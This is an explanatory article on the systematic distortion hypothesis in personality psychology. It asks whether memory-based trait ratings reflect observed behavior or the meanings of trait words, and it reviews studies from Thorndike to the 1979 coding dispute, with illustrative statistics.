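# The systematic distortion hypothesis: do trait ratings reflect behavior or the meanings of words?

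## Why ratings on two trait words go together

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade developed the systematic distortion hypothesis in the 1970s. It holds that when observers rate a group of people on a list of traits from memory, the pattern in the ratings reflects how similar the trait words are in meaning more than which behaviors actually occurred together. If this is right, some apparent findings about personality are about the meanings of trait words.

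Suppose zookeepers rate forty monkeys, and the monkeys rated high on "bold" also tend to be rated high on "curious". The two traits may occur together in monkeys, so that the ones that walk up to a stranger also pull apart a new toy. Or the two words may mean nearly the same thing, so that a keeper who rates a monkey high on one will rate it high on the other. The ratings look the same in both cases, which is why D'Andrade warned as early as 1965 against confusing claims about the world with claims about language.

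### The vocabulary of ratings

A trait rating is a number that a rater gives to show how well a word or sentence describes an individual, for instance from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). Each word or sentence rated on a questionnaire is an item. The correlation between two items measures how closely their ratings move together across individuals. It is 1 if the ratings, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if they have no straight-line relation. "Timid" should correlate negatively with "bold". On a questionnaire about boldness, "timid" would be a reverse-keyed item, which means that agreeing with it indicates a low level of the trait.

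Forty items have 780 correlations among them, which is too many to take in. Factor analysis reduces them to a factor structure, a few dimensions that summarize which items rise and fall together. The best known is the Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and intellect or openness). The factors depend on which words are included. Saucier (2007), in *Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality*, reviewed studies that included many words for moods or many strongly evaluative words, and none of their five-factor solutions reproduced the Big Five. When researchers extract a single factor, it has desirable qualities at one end and undesirable ones at the other.

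The alternative to a rating is coded behavior, a record of acts that an observer makes as they happen, under fixed categories. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, describe the usual scheme, in which the observer scores a one for the most salient category in each period and a zero for the others, then adds up the ones. A count of how often each monkey handled a new object replaces the keeper's rating of "curious."

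Behaviors described by the same trait word need not go together. *Which personality traits are real?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a survey in which people rated themselves on concrete behaviors that all count as easy-going. Their ratings of different behaviors correlated at only about 0.06.

### Five sources of a correlation

Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, separate five mechanisms that can make two ratings correlate. Two of them concern the person being rated (the "target") and make the characteristics themselves correlate, whether or not anyone rates them. In the first, both characteristics have a common cause. For example, a brain injury can cause both headaches and dizziness, so ratings of the two symptoms correlate, but the correlation should vanish among people who all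 have the injury. In the second, one characteristic affects the other, as when someone loses jobs more often because they get into fights easily.

Overlap in meaning, by contrast, has no effect until somebody makes a judgment. "Punctual" and "reliable" both draw on how many minutes a person comes late, so the questionnaire counts the same fact twice. The correlation falls short of 1 because "reliable" also covers other things, such as how long the person takes to return what they borrowed. In the model of Leising and colleagues, the correlation that overlap alone produces is the product of the shared fact's weights in the two words. For example, if lateness has a weight of 0.8 in "punctual" and 0.6 in "reliable" (invented values), the two ratings correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. They interpret that product as the similarity in meaning of the two words.

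A rater's attitude toward a person can also make ratings correlate, even on words that share no meaning. Peter likes Tina and rates her joyful and not at all jealous. Paula dislikes Tom intensely and rates him jealous and not at all joyful. If many raters do this, "joyful" and "jealous" will correlate negatively even if joy and jealousy are unrelated. This is the halo effect, in which a general liking or disliking of someone spreads to ratings of separate traits. The liking may itself start from a real feature of the person. For example, a symmetrical face may lead most people to like its owner, whom they then rate both attractive and intelligent.

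The last reason is response style, a rater's habit of using the scale in a certain way regardless of an item's content. If Peter tends to agree with any statement and Paula does not, Peter will give the people he rates higher marks on every item, which adds a small positive correlation between every pair of items.

Most real correlations probably mix all five, but some designs can separate them. Reverse-keyed items reveal response style, since a rater who agrees with everything calls the same monkey bold and timid. This raises the correlation between the two words, while their opposite meanings lower it. To separate halo from meaning, Pettersson and colleagues, in a 2012 study that Leising and colleagues review, had people describe themselves on thirty sets of four words, such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". "Assertive" is close in meaning to "overbearing" but is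 a favorable word, like "modest". The general factor in people's answers grouped the words by how favorable they were. The size of the halo also differs between populations. Schimmack and Oishi (2020), in *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality*, modeled halo and agreement habits as separate factors and found a halo in American self-ratings strong enough to distort comparisons with Japan.

Another remedy is to take the two ratings from different people. Leising and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 45 samples in which ratings of different traits correlated at 0.16 when they came from the same informant and at only 0.04 when they came from two informants, so most of that correlation was specific to the individual rater. But using different raters does not remove overlap in meaning. If Peter judges whether Tina is punctual and Paula judges whether she is reliable, both are still reporting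 on the same late arrivals. Using different raters also does not remove the effect of a liking that everybody shares. Researchers who suspect overlap in meaning have to measure it separately.

Another source, outside the five, is the rater's implicit personality theory, a set of beliefs about which traits go together in individuals. Leising and colleagues leave stereotypes and illusory correlations out of their model for simplicity. According to *Inferential Costs of Trait Centrality in Impression Formation*, people use the traits they know about to infer neighboring ones they have no information on. For example, a keeper who has never seen a certain bold monkey with a new object may still call the monkey curious, because the keeper believes bold monkeys usually are.

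Believing that two traits occur together is different from using two words that overlap in meaning. "Attractive" and "healthy" are not synonyms, and someone who expects attractive people to be healthy holds a belief about people, which may be true in general even if it is wrong about a particular person. In *Can conceptual beliefs shape impressions from voices?*, Irvine and Lavan (2026) asked participants how likely each pair of ten characteristics was to occur together, and had the same participants rate strangers from short recordings or photographs. The more strongly people believed two characteristics went together, the more strongly their ratings of the two correlated (0.63 for ordinary voices and 0.67 for faces). The raters knew nothing else about these strangers, so the pattern probably doesn't reflect behavior they had observed. Yet Irvine and Lavan concede that beliefs and impressions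 might both reflect real regularities learned from experience. *Personality beliefs shape social judgments from face impressions to stereotypes* similarly suggests that people learn how traits actually correlate, then apply that knowledge even where it misleads them.

### Comparing three tables

Tests of the systematic distortion hypothesis compare three matrices, each with the same items along its rows and columns. The rating matrix shows how the items correlate in ratings, and the behavior matrix shows how they correlate in coded behavior. The semantic matrix shows how similar the items are in meaning, as judged by people or computed from text. Four items make six pairs, so each matrix has six different cells. All the numbers below are invented, and similarity in meaning is scored from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

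| Pair | Rating matrix | Behavior matrix | Semantic matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| bold, curious | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| bold, timid | −0.70 | −0.30 | −0.90 |
| bold, friendly | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| curious, timid | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| curious, friendly | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| timid, friendly | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The matrix correlation is an ordinary correlation between two of these columns, calculated across pairs of items instead of across monkeys. Here it is 0.89 between ratings and meaning, 0.41 between ratings and behavior, and 0.45 between behavior and meaning. It measures how similar the patterns in the two columns are, regardless of the size of the values. If raters exaggerated every correlation in behavior exactly threefold, the matrix correlation between ratings and behavior would still be 1.

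An ordinary significance test would wrongly treat the six pairs as separate pieces of evidence. "Bold" appears in three of them, so if the keepers misunderstand that word, three correlations shift at once. Oksanen points out in *Function mantel* that, in general, a matrix has N(N − 1)/2 entries from just N objects. The usual solution is a permutation test, which Nathan Mantel described in 1967. The analyst leaves one matrix alone and shuffles the item names on the other, moving each row together with its column so that the table stays intact. The analyst then recomputes the matrix correlation and repeats the process many times. The P-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the true labeling does.

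Four items have 24 possible orders. In the example, only the original order gives a correlation as high as 0.89 between ratings and meaning, so P is 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest value possible with four items. The permutation test can give a much higher P than a test that treats the pairs as independent. In *Mantel Test*, Bakker (2026) describes six plots of land in two groups of three, with a matrix correlation of 0.94 over 15 pairs. That would be overwhelming evidence of an association if the pairs were independent, but the permutation test gives P = 0.1 because so many of the shuffles reproduce the same two groups.

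There is a second difficulty. In the invented data, behavior and meaning are themselves correlated, so ratings that followed nothing but meaning would still show some agreement with behavior. The partial correlation deals with this. Write x for ratings, y for behavior and z for meaning:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation between ratings and behavior, holding meaning constant, leaves out the part of each column that meaning can predict. To calculate it, we fit one straight line that predicts ratings from meaning and another that predicts behavior from meaning, then correlate what the two lines leave unexplained. In the example, this gives (0.41 − 0.89 × 0.45) divided by √((1 − 0.89²)(1 − 0.45²)), so the correlation falls from 0.41 to about 0.02. Holding behavior constant instead lowers the correlation between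 ratings and meaning only from 0.89 to 0.87.

Real results like these would fit the systematic distortion hypothesis but would not settle whether it is true. People may have given similar names to acts because the acts do occur together. In that case, the subtraction removes information about behavior as well as about words. Sloppy measurement of behavior would also lower the first figure. The permutation test also has a partial version, but Bakker notes that not all statisticians accept it.

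### Measuring similarity of meaning

The oldest way to fill in a semantic matrix is to ask people. Leising and colleagues report that 15 to 20 judges are enough for very reliable ratings of many properties of items, including similarity in meaning. But what the ratings measure depends heavily on the question. Illithova, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual trait associations predict impressions of highly variable faces*, asked, "If someone is friendly, how likely are they to be nice?" They averaged the answers over both orders of each pair and treated the results as similarity ratings. Asking about likelihood instead of meaning may make little difference for "friendly" and "nice". For "attractive" and "intelligent", two other words on their list, the question measures an implicit personality theory, and a matrix built from such answers cannot show whether the words overlap in meaning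 or the judges just believe that the traits occur together.

Word statistics can measure how similar two words are without human judges. A program counts which words appear near each other in a large body of text, and gives two words a high similarity score if they tend to appear near the same words. This method is weak at distinguishing opposites. "Bold" and "timid" appear in similar sentences about the same kinds of people and animals, so a simple count can score them as similar even though a human judge would rate them as very different.

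An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. Embeddings can handle whole sentences, which most modern questionnaires use. Since 2014, researchers have used several kinds of text-based measures to predict how people's answers will correlate. Opposites can still be a problem, and with reverse-keyed items the predicted correlation may have the wrong sign. Both kinds of computed score also reflect more than language. The people who wrote the texts recorded what they believed about one another and some of what they had seen, so a semantic matrix computed from text may already contain some information about behavior.

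## First doubts, 1920 to 1966: camp records and ratings of strangers

The psychologist Edward Thorndike made the halo effect widely known in 1920 with *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, though others had noticed it as early as 1909. Part of his evidence came from military ratings. According to the handbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets on different qualities correlated at 0.51, 0.58 and 0.64. The handbook attributes such correlations to the judge's general liking or disliking of each man.

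Thorndike thought correlations like these were too high to describe the cadets accurately. But he had no separate record of what they did, so he could not rule out that the good ones really were good at nearly everything. Testing this required watching a group of people, recording what they did, and comparing the record with ratings of the same people.

### Thirty boys at a summer camp

The psychologist Theodore Newcomb compared daily records of behavior with later ratings at a summer camp for boys, and published the results in 1929 and 1931. Every day, observers recorded behaviors that were supposed to be signs of extraversion or introversion. Their daily counts give a behavior matrix. Later the same observers rated each boy on the same behaviors, using a five-point scale, which gives a rating matrix. The boys, the observers and the list of behaviors were the same both times, so a difference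 between the two matrices has to come from the change of method.

Romer and Revelle reprint the results for five of the behaviors and 30 boys. The observers noted whether a boy told of his own past and his exploits, whether he gave loud expressions of delight or disapproval, whether he went beyond necessary questions and answers when talking with counselors, how he spent the quiet hour, and whether he talked a lot at the table. Five behaviors make ten pairs. Three of them show how far apart the two methods could be:

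| Pair of behaviors | Daily records | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Telling of exploits, quiet hour | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Loud expressions, quiet hour | −0.14 | 0.88 |
| Loud expressions, talking at the table | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Average of all ten pairs | 0.16 | 0.76 |

In the records, a boy's loudness barely predicted how much he talked at meals, but raters who called a boy loud nearly always called him talkative too. The lowest correlation in the ratings, 0.61, was still above the highest in the records, 0.52.

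The observers exaggerated the correlations and also changed their pattern, since the matrix correlation between records and ratings across these ten pairs is almost exactly zero. But this second result is weak evidence, because 30 boys are too few to show which behaviors went together most. Two unrelated behaviors will correlate between −0.36 and 0.36 in 19 out of 20 samples of that size, and eight of the ten correlations in the records fall inside that range, so their order may be mostly chance. The gap between the average correlations, 0.16 in the records and 0.76 in the ratings, is much harder to attribute to chance.

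Random error in the counts lowers every correlation between them, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For error alone to reduce a true correlation of 0.76 to 0.16, about four fifths of the variation in the counts would have to be noise. Even two behaviors that always went together would then correlate at only about 0.2. But telling of exploits correlated with loud expressions at 0.52, and talking with counselors correlated with talking at the table at 0.48. A recording rule can also lower correlations systematically, and Romer and Revelle blame the camp's rule that observers record only one category at a time.

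Newcomb concluded that the tight pattern in the ratings came from the observers' assumptions about which behaviors belong together. Those assumptions need not be about the meanings of words. The observers linked telling of exploits most closely with the way a boy spent the quiet hour, at 0.97, though the two descriptions hardly overlap in meaning. An observer who believed in an extravert type could rate a boy on both behaviors from the type, which would be an implicit personality theory. Halo seems a less natural explanation here than it was for the cadets, since it isn't obvious that a boy who talks all through dinner is better or worse than one who doesn't. The camp data are good evidence that the observers added something to what they had recorded, but much weaker evidence of what it was.

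### Rating people one has never spoken to

Newcomb's observers had lived alongside the boys, so their ratings might have captured something the daily records missed. Frank Passini and Warren Norman removed that possibility in *A Universal Conception of Personality Structure?* (1966) by using raters who had seen almost nothing of the people they rated.

In 1963 Norman published 20 rating scales, four for each of five factors that were an early version of the Big Five. Each scale has a description at either end, such as "talkative" and "silent" or "sociable" and "reclusive". He took the scales from Air Force research on eight samples of people, some of whom had known each other for three days and some for more than a year. Much the same factors had appeared in all eight samples. This seemed to support the factors, since a pattern found among both airmen and graduate students might well be true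 of people in general.

Passini and Norman put students who did not know each other in small groups. The students had been in the same room for less than 15 minutes and had had no chance to talk. Each then picked the group members who best fitted either end of each of the 20 scales. Factor analysis of these choices produced the familiar five factors, in a form very similar to the one found when people who have known each other for a long time rate each other.

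These students judged who was talkative and who was responsible from clothes, faces and bearing alone, without having heard anybody talk. A smile might have led a rater to call someone both talkative and sociable, but the rater had not seen the two traits occur together in that person. Most of the pattern must have come from ideas the students already had. Animal researchers later borrowed the method and asked people to rate animals they did not know.

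### Ratings without people

If the pattern comes from the raters, it should appear even when they aren't rating people. Stanley Mulaik tested this in *Are Personality Factors Raters' Conceptual Factors?* (1964). He had people rate real persons, stereotypes, and trait words on the same set of trait scales. To rate a word, they judged how well each scale applied to it, for instance how talkative "sociable" is. Mulaik could then correlate two scales across words, as other researchers correlate them across persons.

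Words have no behavior, so factors in ratings of words can only come from what the raters think the words mean or imply. Mulaik found that these factors resembled the factors from ratings of real people. He argued that researchers therefore could not assume, as they usually did, that a factor in ratings of people belongs to the people rather than to the raters' concepts.

D'Andrade went further in his 1965 essay *Trait Psychology and Componential Analysis* and used no ratings of people at all. He asked people how similar in meaning the terms on Norman's twenty scales were, and put the judgments for all 190 pairs of scales in a matrix. He then analyzed the matrix as if its entries were correlations between ratings, and got factors like the ones Norman had published. Someone who spoke English but had never met any of Norman's students could therefore have produced these factors.

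D'Andrade also analyzed a circle of interpersonal traits, which places each trait along two dimensions, dominance against submission and warmth against coldness. Such a circle shows how much a semantic matrix can predict. In the later version that Romer and Revelle use, eight traits are spaced 45 degrees apart, and the expected correlation between two traits is the cosine of the angle between them. "Dominant" and "extraverted" are neighbors, so they should correlate at 0.71. "Dominant" and "warm" are at right angles and should not correlate, while "dominant" and "submissive" are opposites and should correlate at −1.

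Shweder (2020) makes the essay's implication explicit in *Roy G. D'Andrade*, a memoir of his collaborator. On this view, "talkative", "adventurous" and "sociable" form a cluster called extraversion because the words have similar meanings, and a good record of behavior would show that people who keep to themselves may well be talkative at a dinner party.

Shweder also predicts that people who get angry when someone contradicts them are not especially likely to get angry when someone cuts in front of them in a line, and that people who are afraid of flying are not especially afraid of the dentist. These predictions are about whether people react the same way in different situations, whereas talking and seeking company are two different behaviors with different names. Judgments about how similar two words are can explain why raters link talkativeness and sociability, but they have no direct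 bearing on whether people who get angry in one situation also get angry in others.

Shweder also claims more for D'Andrade's similarity judgments than they can establish. They show that meaning is enough to produce the factors, but Shweder credits D'Andrade with demonstrating that the words cluster mainly because of their meaning and not because the actions correlate. The second half of that claim requires data on actions, such as Newcomb's records. For further evidence, Shweder cites the psychologist Walter Mischel, who in 1968 brought together findings that different signs of the same trait correlate poorly in observed behavior. For example, children who often seek help from their teacher are not typically the ones who seek attention or like to be physically near the teacher, although all three count as signs of "dependency". When researchers collect ratings of the same three signs from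 memory, the correlations tend to be high.

### Structure and agreement

Norman did not accept that his factors existed only in the raters' minds. In *Raters, Ratees, and Randomness in Personality Structure* (1966), he and Lewis Goldberg compared groups whose members knew each other to different degrees. The factor structure was much the same whether or not people were well acquainted, but people who knew each other better agreed more about who had which traits. If ratings reflected only the raters' shared vocabulary, knowing each other better should not have increased their agreement.

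The reply depends on a distinction between structure, which concerns how items go together, and agreement, which concerns whether different raters give the same person the same rating. It is possible to have a great deal of one and none of the other. Suppose Peter and Paula each rate four strangers from 1 to 7 (the numbers are invented):

| Stranger | Peter: talkative | Peter: sociable | Paula: talkative | Paula: sociable |
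|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Second | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Fourth | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Peter's ratings of "talkative" and "sociable" correlate at 0.89, and so do Paula's, so they share the same idea of how the two traits are related. But Peter's ratings of each trait correlate with Paula's at 0, so they do not agree on which strangers are talkative or sociable. Averaging is supposed to cancel the errors of individual raters, but the averages for the two traits still correlate at 0.89, because each rater's errors on one trait come with matching errors on the other. A researcher who looked only at the factor structure could not tell that the ratings were worthless as descriptions of the four strangers.

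This is why Norman and Goldberg looked at agreement. Agreement alone could come from a shared stereotype. If everybody assumes that people with glasses are quiet, Peter and Paula will agree about the person with glasses before he has spoken. But a stereotype based on looks is available from the first minute, so an increase in agreement as people get to know each other suggests that they are learning something about the person, although they may also be learning each other's opinions by talking about him. Later researchers have often failed to find this increase, which makes it less dependable than common sense would suggest.

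Even a large increase in agreement would not refute D'Andrade's main point. Peter and Paula might get to know the four strangers and learn exactly how much each one talks, but nothing about how much each one seeks company. If they inferred the second from the first because the words are close in meaning, they would agree perfectly about both traits. Their ratings of "talkative" would be accurate, but the correlation between "talkative" and "sociable" would come entirely from their inference. Agreement shows that ratings contain some information about the people rated, but it cannot show that the traits go together in those people.

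Passini and Norman's study of strangers does not settle that question either. It shows that raters can produce the five factors without knowing the people they rate, but the factors may still be true of those people. Suppose someone has to guess the height and weight of ten people hidden behind a screen. The guesses will be useless for telling one person from another, but they will correlate with each other because the guesser knows that tall people tend to be heavier. Height and weight really do correlate, very likely among these ten people too. The students may likewise have learned from years of meeting talkative people what other traits they tend to have, or they may have relied on the similar meanings of English words. Both possibilities predict the same five factors, so ratings of strangers cannot distinguish between them without a record of how those strangers actually behave.

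## The systematic distortion hypothesis, 1975 to 1980

To find out whether raters' shared ideas about traits match how people behave, researchers needed groups with both records of members' behavior and ratings of their traits. Shweder and D'Andrade gathered studies of such groups in the 1970s. Shweder had come across D'Andrade's 1965 essay in 1968, and it set the direction of his research for the next ten years. The two met around 1970, when Shweder was returning from fifteen months of fieldwork in India, and began to work together.

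Four publications set out the argument. In *How Relevant Is an Individual Difference Theory of Personality?* (1975), Shweder found that similarity in meaning between questionnaire items predicted how the answers to them correlated. *Likeness and Likelihood in Everyday Thought* (1977) explained why people might confuse the two. Shweder and D'Andrade then reviewed seven studies in *Accurate Reflection or Systematic Distortion?* (1979), a reply to critics, and described a new study in *The Systematic Distortion Hypothesis* (1980).

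### The claim and its prediction

Semin and Greenslade (1985), in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, quote Shweder's most concise statement of the hypothesis, from 1982. It holds that when people infer which traits are likely to occur together, they actually judge which descriptions are alike. It also holds that people recall attitudes, feelings and behaviors that are related in meaning "as if they covaried", whether or not they did.

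The hypothesis therefore predicts that the rating matrix will have the same pattern as the semantic matrix and look unlike the behavior matrix. Both parts are necessary because the raters might be accurate if their ratings matched both matrices, or careless if their ratings matched neither.

The distortion would be systematic because keepers who speak the same language share the same sense of which words are alike. They would all make the same mistake, so averaging their ratings would not remove it.

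### How memory could produce the pattern

Suppose a keeper watches the forty monkeys for a month and then rates them. Shweder and D'Andrade assumed that the keeper sees the individual acts fairly accurately. A monkey either picks up the new toy or doesn't, and an observer who notes it at that moment will usually be right. This is why D'Andrade recommended in 1974 that researchers count acts "using a simple coding scheme" and treat the counts as the record of what happened.

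By the end of the month, the keeper has forgotten most of the details. He remembers that a certain monkey was bold, but not how often it handled new objects. When the questionnaire asks how curious it is, he has to answer, and "curious" seems to fit an animal he thinks of as bold. In Shweder's account, recall under these conditions follows "pathways of conceptual association" instead of how often the behaviors occurred. Each rating can look right on its own, so the error shows up only when a researcher correlates the ratings and finds that boldness and curiosity go together more closely than they did in the monkeys' behavior.

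The camp study hints that raters fill gaps like this. According to Romer and Revelle, Newcomb's observers agreed almost as well about behaviors that at most one of them had seen, such as making one's bed (0.64), as about those that many had seen (0.71).

Shweder took parts of this account from research on judgment. Loren Chapman had studied illusory correlation, in which people report that two things went together when they did not. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

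In *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, Berman and Kenny ran an experiment in which they controlled the true correlations between traits. They chose pairs of traits that people commonly assume to be positively correlated, uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and assigned them to fictitious people so that the actual correlation was positive, zero or negative. Fifty participants then rated these people. The participants' assumptions about which traits go together systematically affected the correlations in their ratings.

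The experimenters made up the facts, so the experiment avoids any argument about whether the behavior was recorded properly. But rating invented people is very different from rating a colleague, and Romer and Revelle acknowledge that such findings may not hold outside the laboratory. Berman and Kenny also selected pairs by whether people assume they occur together, so their result supports a bias from implicit personality theory at least as directly as one from the meanings of words.

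### Magical thinking

In a 1977 paper, Shweder compared personality ratings with magic. Among the Azande of central Africa, healers treated ringworm with fowl excrement and epilepsy with monkey skulls, apparently because each remedy resembled the ailment in some way. Anthropologists had explained magic as an early form of science, as fantasy, and as a way of persuading people. Shweder thought it came from a limitation of all human minds. In his view, someone who expects fowl excrement to affect ringworm because they look alike makes the same mistake as an American who expects talkative people to be adventurous because the words have similar meanings.

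The argument starts from how much information a correlation requires. Suppose the forty monkeys divide up as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Curious | Not curious |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 21 | 9 |
| Not bold | 7 | 3 |

The correlation between boldness and curiosity is zero, because 70% of the bold monkeys are curious and so are 70% of the others. To notice this, the keeper needs all four counts, including the number of monkeys that showed neither trait. The 21 monkeys that are both bold and curious can seem like good evidence that the traits go together when the keeper considers only them.

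People are bad at keeping track of those cases. As the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition (1978) explains in *Cognition as a Residual Category in Anthropology*, Shweder relied on data showing that even college-educated Americans are better at remembering that something happened than that it didn't. They therefore estimate a relationship from how often the two things occurred together (the 21 in the table). If the two things are also similar, they substitute that similarity for the actual relationship.

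Shweder reported only one condition that got people to consider the true correlation, in which they received the numbers already arranged in a table like this one. That fits a memory explanation, since someone reading a table has nothing to remember. It fits less well with Shweder's more radical claim, quoted by Romer and Revelle, that normal adults lack "a concept of correlation" altogether, because people without the concept should have trouble with the table too. But the table also sorts the cases into the right four groups, so the result cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from forgetting and how much from not knowing what to count. Romer and Revelle knew of no research that justified the radical claim.

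The comparison with magic also has a weakness. The Laboratory points out that people who perform a magical rite are often not trying to explain anything, and may be trying to exert social control. If so, it is a mistake to look for a false theory of ringworm in what they do. But this objection barely weakens the argument about ratings, because raters who fill in a questionnaire are asked to describe what somebody is like.

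### Seven studies

The main evidence in the 1979 paper came from seven studies that allowed Shweder and D'Andrade to compare all three matrices. Romer and Revelle give the average matrix correlations:

| Matrices compared | Average matrix correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and meaning | 0.75 |
| Behavior and meaning | 0.26 |
| Behavior and ratings | 0.25 |

Similarity in word meaning predicted which traits would go together in the ratings much better than records of people's behavior did. Squaring the correlations shows that, roughly, meaning accounts for 56% of the variation among the cells of the rating matrix and behavior for 6%.

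Even that 6% may owe something to meaning, because behavior and meaning are themselves correlated at 0.26. The partial correlation between ratings and behavior, with meaning held constant, is

$$\frac{0.25 - 0.75 \times 0.26}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.75^2)(1 - 0.26^2)}} \approx 0.09$$

Holding behavior constant instead hardly lowers the correlation between ratings and meaning, from 0.75 to 0.73. On these figures, if we know how similar two items are in meaning, also knowing how they went together in behavior barely helps us predict how they go together in the ratings.

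This calculation is only an illustration, because it uses averages. The proper method is to calculate a partial correlation within each study, and the results could vary widely. An average of 0.25 might come from seven similar results or from a few high ones and several near zero.

Random error in the behavior counts is a more obvious worry, since it would lower both correlations that involve behavior. But it would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If error had cut both correlations in half, the true values would be 0.50 and 0.52, and the partial correlation would still be only about 0.19, because correcting for the error also strengthens the link between behavior and meaning, so more is subtracted. A coding method that distorted the pattern of the behavior matrix, as critics soon alleged, would be a much more serious problem than random error.

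Shweder and D'Andrade also drew on the size of the correlations, which were small and often near zero in coded behavior but larger in ratings. This finding is separate from the matrix correlations, which compare only the pattern of the correlations, not their size.

The 0.75 is harder to interpret. Shweder and D'Andrade took it to show the influence of language, but the people who judged similarity of meaning may also have drawn on their beliefs about people. Semin and Greenslade cite a 1981 study by Gara and Rosenberg, who tried to separate the two and concluded that judgments of similar meaning reflect both the features that words share and beliefs about which traits occur together. If so, the 0.75 combines overlap in meaning with implicit personality theory.

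### A family on videotape

The 1980 paper added a study that D'Andrade had conducted with a videotape of a family of four. Three observers watched the tape and noted each time a family member did something in one of 11 categories: agree, comply, praise, advise, inform, suggest, question, criticize, disagree, joke and ridicule. They could put one act into more than one category. D'Andrade compared their records with ratings of the same four people, made from memory on a 1-to-7 scale.

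Eleven categories make 55 pairs. For each pair, D'Andrade calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation based on rank order. To find the tau for agreeing and disagreeing, take any two family members and check whether the one who agreed more also disagreed more. Tau is the share of such comparisons where the answer is yes, minus the share where it is no. Romer and Revelle reprint all the values, including these six:

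| Pair of categories | Coded while watching | Rated from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, disagree | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Agree, comply | −0.67 | 0.28 |
| Advise, suggest | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Criticize, disagree | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Criticize, ridicule | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Praise, criticize | −1.00 | −0.46 |

On the tape, the family members ranked in exactly the same order for agreeing and disagreeing. Perhaps some of them mostly reacted to what the others said, since those who asked the most questions tended to do less of both. Working from memory, the raters described people who agreed more as disagreeing less, as one would expect from the meanings of the words. In the last two rows, the raters were right that criticism went with ridicule and that the people who praised most criticized least, but the meanings of the words would also lead one to expect both results.

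The pattern holds across all 55 pairs of acts. Romer and Revelle mark ten pairs as similar in meaning, such as "advise" and "suggest". In the ratings, these ten averaged a tau of 0.31, and the other 45 averaged about −0.07. In the coding, the ten similar pairs averaged −0.17 and the rest about −0.09, so acts with similar names were no more likely to go together than other acts. The matrix correlation between the coding and the ratings was 0.22, close to the average in the seven earlier studies.

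This study carries extra weight because D'Andrade's categories are all verbs for observable acts, which one might have expected raters to remember more accurately than traits like "sociable". Semin and Greenslade observe that the other research supporting the hypothesis used trait adjectives, or a mixture of adjectives and words for acts.

With only four people, however, there are just six comparisons, so each tau in the coding has to be a multiple of one third. Two unrelated behaviors would reach 0.67 or more in either direction a third of the time by chance, and 16 of the 55 values in the coding are that large, about as many as chance would produce. We therefore cannot tell from the tape whether people who agree a lot generally disagree a lot too.

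That matters less for the test of memory, because the raters had to describe these four people on this tape, and accurate ratings should have reproduced whatever pattern it contained. But where two family members had nearly equal counts, a single act could reverse their order and change several values of tau at once. The matrix correlation is also sensitive to single pairs. Leaving out the pair "agree" and "disagree" would raise it to about 0.33.

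### How much the hypothesis claims

Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that there may be stable differences between individuals, as Romer and Revelle acknowledge. They denied that ratings from memory reveal how those differences are organized. A keeper may know which monkeys reliably approach strangers and which reliably hide, but on this view the keeper's ratings cannot establish that the monkeys that approach strangers are also the ones that investigate toys.

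Ratings can therefore be partly accurate about each behavior and still mislead about how behaviors correlate with each other. In Newcomb's data, ratings of a behavior correlated at 0.41 on average with the recorded frequency of the same behavior. This is evidence that the observers had learned something about individual boys, which is consistent with the systematic distortion hypothesis.

The hypothesis is still a serious challenge to personality research, because most models of personality structure come from rating scales, questionnaires and interviews.

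Shweder sometimes went further, arguing in the 1977 paper that personality traits for the most part cannot be found in behavior and are creations of magical thinking. Distorted ratings alone cannot establish this, because behavior might still be organized into broad traits that differ from the ones raters describe, or into the same traits more loosely. The claim also requires trusting the low correlations in the coded behavior, which depend on which acts the observers chose to record and how they counted them.

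Critics objected in 1979 that counting acts is not enough to measure a complex psychological concept. Shweder and D'Andrade called this "true but beside the point". They used simple counts as a direct record of behavior to compare with memory, because they wanted to know whether memory distorts, not to build a personality test.

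## The dispute over how behavior was coded, 1979 to 1985

In the seven studies that Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed, ratings from memory matched the meanings of the words much better than they matched coded behavior. This is evidence against the ratings only if the observers coded the behavior properly. The psychologists Jack Block, Daniel Weiss and Avril Thorne questioned whether they had in *How Relevant Is a Semantic Similarity Interpretation of Personality Ratings?* (1979), whose title parodies one Shweder had used in 1975.

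### Counts as a check on memory

Block, Weiss and Thorne objected that counts are too crude for psychological concepts. Suppose one child teases classmates ten times in a week and another breaks a classmate's glasses on purpose. A count of hostile acts gives the first child a 10 and the second a 1, but most teachers would rate the second child as more hostile because they consider how serious an act was and what provoked it. When ratings and counts disagree, the raters may have noticed something that the counts left out.

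Romer and Revelle explain the critics' point that defining a category differently can change the correlations between types of behavior, so the rating matrix and the behavior matrix may match poorly for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, "hostile" may correlate with "sociable" if it includes teasing, since a child needs company to tease anyone, but probably won't if it includes only sulking. According to Semin and Greenslade, Block and his colleagues also complained that researchers had used the idea of similarity in meaning without working out what it meant.

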